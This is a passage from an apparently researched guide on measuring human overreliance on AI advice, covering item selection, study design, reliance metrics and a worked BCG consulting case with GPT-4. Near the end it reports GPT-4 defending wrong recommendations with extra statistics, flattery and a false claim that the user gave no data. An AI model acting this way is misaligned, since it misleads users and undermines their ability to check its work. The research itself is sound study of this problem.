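After participants answer an item, researchers can ask them how difficult it was, whether it resembled their normal work and whether they suspected a trick. These ratings are most useful alongside accuracy. The bat-and-ball problem feels easy, but many people get it wrong on their own, so accepting a wrong answer from the AI wouldn't show that the AI had misled them. An item that people solve but describe as tricky is also unsuitable because it doesn't look ordinary.

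Checking someone else's answer can take more or less time than solving the problem. To measure checking time, researchers can give another group the question with a reply and ask whether the reply is right. Some people in this group should see a correct reply, as in the main study. If finding the error in a wrong reply takes six minutes and the study allows two, participants may accept the reply only because they ran out of time.

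An average can hide unsuitable items. Ten items with an average unaided accuracy of 80% could include six that everyone solves and four that only half of people solve. Researchers need a minimum accuracy for each item as well as a good average. They also need the items paired with correct advice to be about as difficult as the items paired with wrong advice, because people tend to rely on advice more when a question is hard.

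A pilot should cover data collection and scoring too. Shi and colleagues scored the most common answer to each question. On one dataset, they initially had about seven unaided responses per question but only about three assisted ones, and the unaided group looked more accurate only because more people had answered each question. On another dataset, their scoring program rejected true-or-false answers that weren't in a particular format. It silently dropped 25.8% of the unaided responses but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose interface controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage.

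### One study's entry criteria

In their October 2026 study, Shi and colleagues also required at least 90% of each dataset's labels to be accurate, as supported by experts or a curated answer key. The model used for screening had to score below 70% on the dataset. The tasks had to be realistic, relevant to overseeing AI and legally available.

The researchers considered more than forty datasets and ran the screening model on 100 to 200 items from each one that passed an initial review. They most often excluded datasets because the model did too well. For example, it scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden backdoors in code. They excluded others because they relied on a language model's verdicts that no person had validated. They later dropped one dataset because it was unrealistic and slow for people to complete, and another because it overlapped with one they were already using.

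These limits are better suited to comparing whole datasets than to selecting wrong-advice items. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 items has 100 wrong answers in its key, and the model scores 70%. The model appears to fail 300 items, but up to 100 of those failures could be errors in the key. Anyone reusing the failures to measure overreliance would have to check each one.

### Five items after a pilot

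The items and results below are invented. An item passes if all three blind checkers agree with the key, at least four in five AI replies are wrong, and the replies are rated at least 4 out of 5 on average for how sure they sound. At least 24 of 30 people must also solve it without help, and they must rate its difficulty at 2.5 out of 5 or lower on average. In this example, people could check every reply in under three minutes, and few suspected a trick.

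| Item | Checkers who agree with key | Wrong replies | How sure it sounds | Solved unaided | Rated difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse the returned coat | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 | 26 of 30 | 2.1 | Pass |
| Choose the cheaper supplier, with a delivery charge in an email | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 4.4 | 28 of 30 | 1.8 | Fail: the model usually gets it right |
| Convert a travel expense when the policy doesn't say which day's exchange rate to use | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 4.5 | 13 of 30 | 2.4 | Fail: more than one answer is defensible |
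| Schedule a call across time zones on the day the clocks change | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 4.7 | 12 of 30 | 1.9 | Fail: most people get it wrong too |
| Total an invoice that includes a refunded item | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 2.2 | 27 of 30 | 1.7 | Fail: the reply tells the user to check the total |

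## Running the study and calculating overreliance

After items pass the pilot, the study's design can still change how much people rely on the AI. Two teams could use the same items and report different overreliance rates because one team paid participants for accurate answers, put the wrong advice late in the session, or asked for an answer before showing the advice.

### What people would have answered without the advice

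A participant who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have given it anyway. Researchers can account for this by having a comparison group do the items without AI, or by asking each participant for an answer before showing the AI's advice.

If researchers compare people who have AI with a group that works without it, the people who have AI can use it as they normally would. The researchers learn how much the advice changed the answers of the group with AI overall, but not whose answers it changed. They also have to keep the comparison group from using AI, which is difficult online. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let people in the baseline group use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so their scores don't strictly measure unaided accuracy.

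Having participants answer before they see the AI's advice shows who gave up a right answer, but it may also make them more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) required a first answer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* to imitate a student who tries a problem before asking ChatGPT. They argue that paid online workers have little reason to engage with a task, so showing them advice immediately can inflate measured overreliance. They concede that answering first also forces people to think, and that many real users will skip this step.

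Fogliato and colleagues tested the difference directly. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested along with the case, while others made their own prediction first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed the data, reports that the original study found no clear difference in accuracy. But accuracy combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the two groups may still have differed in how often they accepted wrong advice.

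A study with enough participants can use both methods. One group works without AI, another sees the advice from the start, and a third answers before and after seeing it. Some people change their minds on a second look even without advice, so the group without AI could also answer twice.

### How often the advice is wrong, and when

In Zhang, Tong and colleagues' *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, participants read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's profession with the help of a classifier's predictions. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, and randomised the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them. Having one wrong prediction per block let the researchers measure overreliance at ten points in the session. It also meant that the predictions participants saw were 80% accurate,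 close to the classifier's 86% on test data.

Among people who did all 50 tasks in one session, the fitted rate of accepting wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Other participants did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks, but this made no clear difference overall. The study had only 47 usable participants across four groups, so one person's answer in a group of 12 moved a block's result by about eight percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether people were getting tired or coming to trust the classifier. Either way, an item may mislead more people late in a session than early on, so researchers should vary its position between participants.

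One error in five is still far more than users of a good model would see. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human vigilance, which found that people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and as the watch goes on. Anthis and colleagues found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors. Both findings suggest that a study with frequent errors could underestimate overreliance in normal use.

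To imitate rare errors, researchers can give each participant one item with wrong advice after a long run of items with correct advice. With 600 participants and 20 items each, this produces 600 responses to wrong advice while keeping the error rate at 5%. Researchers can't use this design to identify which individuals tend to overrely, because each person sees only one error.

An obvious mistake early in the session could also put people off the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted something a participant was nearly sure of and the participant's belief barely changed. In the next round, participants moved slightly less (0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1) towards the AI's recommendation. Two related measures showed no significant change, so the evidence for such an order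 effect is weak.

### Feedback, payment and time

Feedback teaches participants how reliable the AI is. Jones and colleagues found that people became much more sceptical of a consistently wrong assistant once they learned the right answers. Researchers who want to know how people respond to the AI before they learn about its errors should withhold feedback until the end. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave feedback on two practice reviews so that participants understood the task, but none on the 16 reviews in the main task.

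Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to check the advice, but it didn't eliminate overreliance in the film experiments. The payment rule can also distort the measurement. Bo and colleagues paid for right answers both before and after the advice, and they note that this may have encouraged hedging. A participant torn between two options could choose one before the advice and the other afterwards, which would guarantee one bonus if either was right. If the AI had recommended the second option, this switch would look like reliance. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random at the end, removes the benefit of hedging.

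Instructions and time limits can push people towards the AI too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 participants rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that gave false information. They told participants to use the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously, or their pay might be reduced. They also designed the tasks so that participants would need the chatbot's help to finish within 15 minutes. This made sure that people used it but left them less time to check its claims. Some of the errors people accepted may reflect the time limit rather than their willingness to believe the chatbot.

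### Enough items as well as enough people

Adding participants doesn't make up for having few items. Suppose the share of people who accept wrong advice varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If researchers choose *J* items at random, the average acceptance rate has a standard error of at least 20/√*J* points, however many people take part. This minimum is 14 points with two items, 10 with four and 4 with 25.

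Bo and colleagues had 400 participants but only two items for each kind of task, so their rates describe those particular questions much better than the task in general. Comparing groups is safer when everyone gets the same items, because an unusually tempting item affects every group. But an intervention such as a warning label may work on one item and not on another, so even a comparison needs a range of items.

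### Consent and debriefing

If researchers tell participants that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, the participants will look for errors. Researchers can instead give them accurate but incomplete information. A consent form might say that participants will answer work questions with an AI's help, that the AI can make mistakes, and that the researchers will explain the full purpose afterwards. People who agree to take part then know that the researchers are withholding something. The form shouldn't describe the advice as reliable, or imply that a live model is answering if the replies are recordings.

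Participants may still guess the study's purpose. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could have inferred that the experiment was about reliance and become more cautious. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they suspected, before debriefing them, and report the results with and without those who guessed.

During the debriefing, researchers explain why they withheld information, identify the wrong advice and give the right answers. Without these corrections, a participant who later visited Copenhagen could rely on the false admission prices and locations that Liu and colleagues' chatbot gave. Researchers should also let participants withdraw their data. When participants know each other, researchers can ask them not to discuss the study until it is over.

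### Measures of overreliance

Suppose two comparable groups answer a set of wrong-advice items, and only one group sees the advice.

| Answer | Without AI | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 45% |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | 20% | 50% |
| Another wrong answer | 10% | 5% |

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice, which is 50% here. But 20% of people give that answer without any advice, so the measure overstates the AI's influence. Subtracting them gives the agreement that the advice caused:

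agreement with advice − same answer without AI = 50% − 20% = 30 points.

The loss against unaided accuracy is

accuracy without AI − accuracy with advice = 70% − 45% = 25 points.

The loss is smaller than the added agreement because five of the 30 points came from people who would otherwise have made a different mistake. These are net figures, so a few people may have moved in the opposite direction.

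If participants answer before seeing the advice, researchers can count harmful switches directly:

harmful switching = right first answers changed to the AI's wrong answer / all right first answers on wrong-advice items.

Suppose 100 people answer before seeing the AI's wrong answer, and 70 are right. Of those 70, 25 switch to the AI's answer and 45 keep their own. The overreliance rate is 25/70, or about 36%. This is higher than the 25-point drop in accuracy because it excludes the 30 people who were wrong at first.

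#### Paired measures

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that cover both kinds of mistake. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right:

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

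RAIR = wrong answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice.

In the example, RSR is 45/70, or 64%. Calculating RAIR requires items where the advice is right. If eight of the 30 people who were initially wrong on those items adopt the advice, accuracy rises from 70% to 78% and RAIR is 8/30, or 27%. The best possible score on each measure is 100%.

Neither measure includes cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

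Researchers need to report both numbers because a change to the AI can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features mattered, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A single score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, but there was no sign that they helped people catch its errors.

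The names of these measures vary. Raees and Papangelis show that researchers have called the same event (sticking with a wrong answer despite correct advice) "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" and "detrimental self-reliance". A paper should therefore give its formula as well as the name. Raees and Papangelis also note that little research has examined whether the measures are valid across fields.

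Reliance also needs to be measured separately from the quality of the final decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* notes that researchers often confuse the two. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example in which two people, Avery and Blake, classify images with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can tell perfectly when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone, and Blake is 50% accurate. With the AI, Avery reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake reaches 55%, although both use its advice equally well.

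#### Errors in longer work

A summary or travel plan has no single answer to compare with the AI's. Liu and colleagues planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and measured the share that remained in each participant's finished work. This measure is easy to understand, but a participant who writes a very short summary will keep few errors even if they caught none. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only errors on points that the participant's text covers.

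For the survival task, the researchers scored each person's rankings against an expert's, took the difference between the scores with and without the chatbot, and rescaled it using the lowest and highest differences in the sample. The least affected participant therefore gets a score of zero, even if the chatbot did affect them.

### Adjusting results to real error rates

Studies usually contain much more wrong advice than people see in normal use, so their overall results can't be applied directly. If *G* is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right, *L* is the loss when it is wrong, and *e* is the share of wrong advice, the overall change is

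(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*.

In the example, *G* is 8 points and *L* is 25. If 25% of the advice were wrong, researchers would measure a change of 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 25 = −0.25 points and might conclude that the AI made no difference. At an error rate of 3%, the same behaviour gives 0.97 × 8 − 0.03 × 25, about +7.0 points. The gains and losses cancel when the error rate *e* is *G*/(*G* + *L*), about 24% here. Shi and colleagues' October 2026 results, where large effects nearly cancelled, depended on the error rate in the same way.

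Adjusting for the AI's normal error rate makes a large difference to Schemmer and colleagues' results. Their classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose eight reviews with right advice and eight with wrong advice for the study. Among people who saw no explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. These people corrected 30% of their initially wrong answers when the advice was right (RAIR) and kept 72% of their initially right answers when it was wrong (RSR). If they were equally accurate at first on both sets of reviews and never changed an answer that the AI agreed with, they would have finished with about 69% right when the advice was right and 40% when it was wrong. At the classifier's normal error rate of 14%, their overall accuracy would be 0.86 × 69 + 0.14 × 40, or about 65%, which is a gain of about nine points instead of a loss of nearly two.

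This calculation assumes people behave the same at both error rates, which is doubtful. People may check less when errors are rare, and *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) cites evidence that AI predictions can crowd out people's effort to gather or process information. If so, both *G* and *L* would be larger in normal use than in the study. The calculation also assumes the study's wrong-advice items resemble the model's usual errors, but researchers don't choose deceptively hard items for how typical they are.

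Even a correctly adjusted total is a poor measure of overreliance, because wrong-advice items count for little in it when the error rate is low. If everyone in the example gave up their right answer whenever the AI was wrong, a loss of 70 points, the overall change at a 3% error rate would still be +5.7 points. Researchers should therefore report the loss on wrong-advice items next to the adjusted total. The total also gives every answer equal weight. At a 3% error rate, the original example becomes a net harm if losing a right answer does more than about ten times as much harm as gaining one does good.

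### When deferring is reasonable

Someone who follows an adviser that is nearly always right will occasionally accept a wrong answer, and it may be unfair to call this a mistake. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which a person is 60% accurate and the AI is 99.999% accurate. If the person is unsure, following the AI is clearly sensible. Under the usual definition, the same choice counts as inappropriate if the AI turns out to be wrong.

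Fok and Weld's other example is a pair of identical loan applications. The AI recommends approving both, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, the lender relied appropriately in one case and overrelied in the other, although nothing distinguished the two applications when the lender decided. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. A photographer who normally uses automatic exposure but overrides it in snow is following a good strategy, even if the automatic setting would have worked that day.

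This objection is serious for deceptively hard items, because researchers choose them to look routine. Participants have no warning sign like the snow, so they can catch the error only by checking answers that are usually right. Suppose a model is wrong 3% of the time, and a two-minute check catches 80% of its errors. Checking 100 replies takes 200 minutes and catches 2.4 errors on average, or one every 83 minutes. That would be worthwhile for replies about drug doses but probably not for replies about returned coats.

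#### A benchmark for good decisions

Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate relying too much from relying in the wrong places. They consider only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer in those cases:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer).

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible in the case. A person overrelies if their *γ* is higher than the ideal decision-maker's. Even the ideal decision-maker may accept some wrong answers, because the visible information can favour the AI's answer when it is mistaken.

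In an invented example, a clerk and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on each of the 80 routine cases and a 20% chance on each of the 20 unusual ones, which the clerk can recognise.

| Way of deciding | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep the clerk's answer | 24 |
| Always follow the AI | 76 |
| Follow the AI on the 80 routine cases only | 88 |
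| Follow the AI 90 times, choosing the best cases | 82 |
| What the clerk does: follow the AI on 78 routine cases and 12 unusual ones | 79.2 |

The better of the two fixed rules scores 76 and the ideal decision-maker scores 88, so good judgement can add up to 12 correct answers. The clerk follows the AI 90 times instead of 80, which lowers the best possible score from 88 to 82. Guo and colleagues call this 6-answer drop reliance loss, and it is 50% of the possible gain. The clerk actually scores 79.2, because following the AI in the wrong cases loses another 2.8 answers, or 23% of the possible gain, which is called discrimination loss.

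Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which supports Bansal and colleagues' suspicion of overreliance. But following it too often lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so simply persuading them to trust it less would not have helped much.

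In another experiment they reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was much better than the participants. Someone who followed it on every review would have accepted all of its errors and still beaten the average performance in every condition.

The benchmark requires a first answer from each participant and assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how reliable the person and the AI are in each kind of case, which a real participant has to guess. When every case is a different text, the ideal score estimated from the observed data can be too high. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

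The share of wrong advice in a study affects whether deferring is reasonable. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, a participant who always followed the classifier would have scored 50% on the chosen reviews, compared with 86% on typical ones. Participants didn't know the classifier's accuracy, so someone who assumed it was generally good could have looked overreliant because of how the researchers chose the reviews. Researchers can tell participants how accurate a model normally is, provided they add that the study's questions may not be typical.

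A high rate of accepted errors matters even when deferring to the AI is reasonable. A company that relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know if the staff miss half of them. The benchmark helps the company decide whether to train the staff, give them more time or find another safeguard.

### People and a model on 1,886 items

The May 2026 study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* shows how hard it can be to find suitable errors in existing tests. The researchers drew 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension, science questions and conversations with possibly deceptive chatbots. They compared GPT-5-mini with 420 people who worked without the study's AI assistance. They excluded a set of factual questions on which the model was almost perfect. On the remaining test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the most common human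 answer was right 49.9% of the time.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Since the model got about 31% wrong, people could correct fewer than a third of its errors. A researcher who used all the model's errors to measure overreliance would mostly be testing people on questions they couldn't answer.

The researchers also tried sending items to people when the model's confidence was low. The best version scored 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 points, and they estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

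In the assisted condition, people saw the model's top two answers. This makes wrong advice hard to define, because the second answer could be right when the first was wrong. The researchers observed that even in those cases, people tended to choose the first answer and discount the second. Recording which answer each person chose would make it possible to count these errors directly.

It would also be a mistake to use these participants' gain on items the model got right to estimate their gain when the model has a 3% error rate. Those items came from the part of the test where the model was least confident, and people may need less help on questions it answers confidently.

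### A trial of three interventions

Bo and colleagues tested whether changes to a chatbot's answers could reduce overreliance. They randomly assigned 400 participants to see plain advice from GPT-4o or one of three altered versions. One added a disclaimer reminding people to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The last gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. About half of the advice was wrong.

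On the two law-school questions, the researchers measured how often people followed correct advice and how often they kept their own answer when the advice wouldn't have helped. They also divided the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Kept own answer against wrong advice | Ratio |
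|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated significantly increased how often people kept their own answer. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04). That result is fragile because Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons across both tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if none of the interventions had any effect, about two of the 36 *p*-values would be expected to fall below 0.05.

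The ratio can also be the same for people who behave very differently, so the two rates are more informative. For example, the ratio is 1.5 for people who follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and also for people who follow 15% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice.

Bo and colleagues use the name relative self-reliance, but unlike Schemmer and colleagues' measure, theirs also counts people who start with a wrong answer and switch to the AI's different wrong answer. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so in many of the cases counted as overreliance, they may not have started with a right answer. Questions this difficult would fail the pilot for deceptively hard items.

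The other task was to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Here the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The measured rate of overreliance depended heavily on the cut-off. With plain advice, people followed unhelpful estimates 85% of the time if moving more than 1% of the way towards the estimate counted as following it, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the estimate almost completely. Researchers who use numerical answers should choose the cut-off before they see the data.

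No intervention significantly improved the ratio on this task. Leaving the answer unstated made people less likely to follow bad estimates, but at the lowest cut-off it also made them less likely to follow good ones, with the rate falling from 91% to 67%. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided well. On the law-school questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

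## A worked case from consulting

In 2023, a team from several business schools and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) built a task that BCG consultants usually got right and GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* that consultants who had GPT-4 did worse on the task than those who worked alone.

Finding such a task took several rounds of testing, because GPT-4 was already good at much of the firm's work. In another part of the experiment, 385 consultants worked through 18 short tasks to plan the launch of a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The researchers also wanted a task that consultants would do well on their own but could not complete by pasting the instructions into GPT-4.

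### Building the case

The researchers adapted a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews, about a clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Participants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a short note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and how to improve that brand.

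The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed for the decision, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. In an invented example, the spreadsheet might show that one brand's sales are growing fastest, while a manager says in an interview that most of the growth came from a single order that won't be repeated. Someone who reads both can connect the two facts. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions, data and interviews. The researchers tested and revised the case several times before the experiment to make sure GPT-4 couldn't solve it without a lot of guidance.

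### Who took part and what they did

Of the 758 consultants in the experiment, 373 worked on the brand case. The researchers randomly assigned 129 of them to work without AI, 119 to have access to GPT-4, and 125 to have access to GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it well. Participants with AI could ask it anything, and the platform recorded every exchange.

Everyone first did a similar task without AI, recommending which of the company's three distribution channels to concentrate on. This let the researchers adjust for differences in ability, but it doesn't show what each person would have answered on the brand case without AI, because the question was different.

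Participants had a reason to try hard. Honest effort earned them recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, but the bottom 5% lost that recognition, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

BCG consultants marked each recommended brand as right or wrong. Other graders, who didn't know the right answer, rated each note from 1 to 10 on how coherent and persuasive it was.

### Results

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
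|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average coherence rating | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

In the two AI groups combined, about 65% of participants chose the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI. Given the number of participants, the true difference on this case could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 28 points.

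Fortune (2023) put the drop at about 23%, which is the same result expressed as a share of the 84.5% who succeeded alone. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, 23% is also the estimated minimum share of consultants who chose wrongly with AI among those who would have chosen correctly on their own. The true share could be higher, since GPT-4 may have helped some people who would otherwise have been wrong.

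The training may have made matters worse, but the evidence is weak, because the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.08). On the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 did well, the same training improved the quality of people's answers. Training people to prompt a model could plausibly help where the model is strong and increase overreliance where it is weak, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

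Lack of time probably doesn't explain the errors. Participants with AI finished about half an hour before the limit on average, so most of them could have gone back to the interview notes.

Notes written with GPT-4 got higher ratings for coherence even when they recommended the wrong brand. Among participants who chose wrongly, those without AI averaged 5.3, and GPT-4 added an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong notes written with AI therefore scored about 7, while right notes written without it averaged 6.0, so a manager who judged them by coherence would often have preferred the wrong ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 20 people in the group without AI chose the wrong brand.

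### How good an item was it?

In the consulting study, 84.5% of people solved the brand case without AI. That makes it much easier to interpret than the film or law-school questions in other studies, which most participants got wrong on their own.

It was also realistic. A senior BCG manager described the tasks as close to part of the consultants' daily work, and 11 managing directors and partners confirmed in a survey that the firm values the skills involved. However, people who have passed consulting interviews may expect a case to contain a catch, and these participants knew that researchers were studying them. If this made them more careful than usual, the experiment could underestimate overreliance in ordinary work. The participants were also volunteers early in their careers, and more senior consultants might respond differently. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative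 AI* reports that they had up to four years' work experience on average.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the case has a single correct answer. The results give some reason to think it does. With three brands to choose from, 84.5% of the people working without AI picked the one in the answer key, which would be surprising if the documents supported several choices equally. Still, the same firm selected and trained these people, so they may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

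Less is known about how reliably GPT-4 failed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe repeated pretests but don't give a failure rate, and participants used the model live with their own prompts, so some probably got the right answer from it. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to only 80% of the people who had it, and had no effect on the rest, the loss among those who received wrong advice would be 19/0.8, or about 24 points.

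The most serious weakness, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, is that there was only one case. Testing 373 people doesn't make up for this, since the effect could be very different on similar cases. The researchers also revised the case until GPT-4 struggled with it, so it may not be typical of the firm's work. The 19-point drop is good evidence that access to AI can make skilled people worse at a familiar kind of task, but it isn't an estimate of how much AI harms consultants' work in general.

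The experiment also can't show whether the same people would have rejected good advice. Participants on the brand case didn't do the shoe tasks, so the researchers couldn't compare how each person responded to GPT-4's errors and to its correct answers.

### Copying, persuasion or less effort

People with AI could have scored lower for several reasons. Some may have copied GPT-4's recommendation without thinking about it. Others may have examined it and found it convincing. Still others may have read the documents less carefully because they had help, and missed the detail themselves.

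GPT-4 can draft a note in seconds, so a participant could analyse the documents as carefully as someone working alone and still finish early. The time saved is therefore not conclusive evidence of overreliance.

*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, concludes that overreliance caused the failure. That is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because they record only whether each person chose the right brand. The recorded conversations provide better evidence.

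#### Three ways of working with GPT-4

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe an analysis of nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and the 244 participants who had access to it. They sorted these people into three groups:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout the task, often questioning its output.
- "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for particular jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.
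- "Self-automators" (27%) gave GPT-4 the whole task and changed little or nothing in its answer.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. This fits the idea that doing the analysis oneself protects against the model's errors, but participants chose their own way of working. Better analysts may have been more likely to keep control, and they might have done better however they used GPT-4. The group was also small, at about 34 people.

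Judging from the logs, direct copying was probably only part of the problem. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, also from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of self-automators, or about 29 people, accepted GPT-4's output without any changes. In the group with AI, 85 people chose the wrong brand, whereas about 38 would have done so at the error rate of the group without AI. Even if all 29 copied a wrong answer, they would account for only 29 of the roughly 47 extra errors. The other self-automators made only superficial edits, so they could account for the rest.

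But some people who did check were also misled. Candelon and colleagues report that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confident defence of a wrong answer convinced them. Fortune's 2023 article, which drew on interviews with participants, reported that GPT-4 could justify almost any recommendation.

#### What happened when people challenged the model

A second study of the logs looked at 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case. Walsh summarises the findings in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion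 and suggested that the user hadn't provided any financial data.

This shows why asking a chatbot whether it is sure can be a poor check. Consultants who stayed in the conversation mostly got more reasons to accept the original answer, whereas reopening the interview notes would have given them independent evidence. The study doesn't show how many errors this caused because it had no comparison group whose model responded neutrally to challenges. The behaviour is also specific to the 2023 version of GPT-4, as Downes points out, and a newer model might respond differently or solve the case outright.

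Researchers could measure reliance more directly by using the same logs to compare the brand GPT-4 recommended to each participant with the brand in that person's final note. If someone chose a wrong brand that GPT-4 never recommended, the mistake had another cause.

### Data science tasks in 2024

A later experiment at BCG shows that people with AI don't always do worse on tasks that the model can't solve alone. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report results from 487 consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their normal work. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, with training in how to use it, or training in using Google and programming websites. As a benchmark, 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

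Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One was to write code that cleaned and combined two sets of sales data. Another was to find mistakes in statistical work presented as AI output, interpret charts and calculate probabilities. The third was to build a model from past football results and judge how predictable the matches were. The researchers designed all three so that anyone who let ChatGPT answer alone would get a wrong answer.

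Consultants with ChatGPT nevertheless scored higher than those without it, by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction, probably because few consultants could do the work alone. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics, so they would have had few correct answers for bad advice to change, and ChatGPT could help them with individual steps even though it couldn't complete the task. On the brand case, most people were right without help, so a misleading recommendation could turn many more correct answers into wrong ones.

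The scoring also affected the size of the measured gain. On the coding task, participants got credit for each of ten steps they completed correctly. Only five of the 167 people with ChatGPT got all ten steps right, and none of the 133 without it did. If the researchers had marked the final answer as right or wrong, as in the brand case, the gain would have been 3 points instead of 49.

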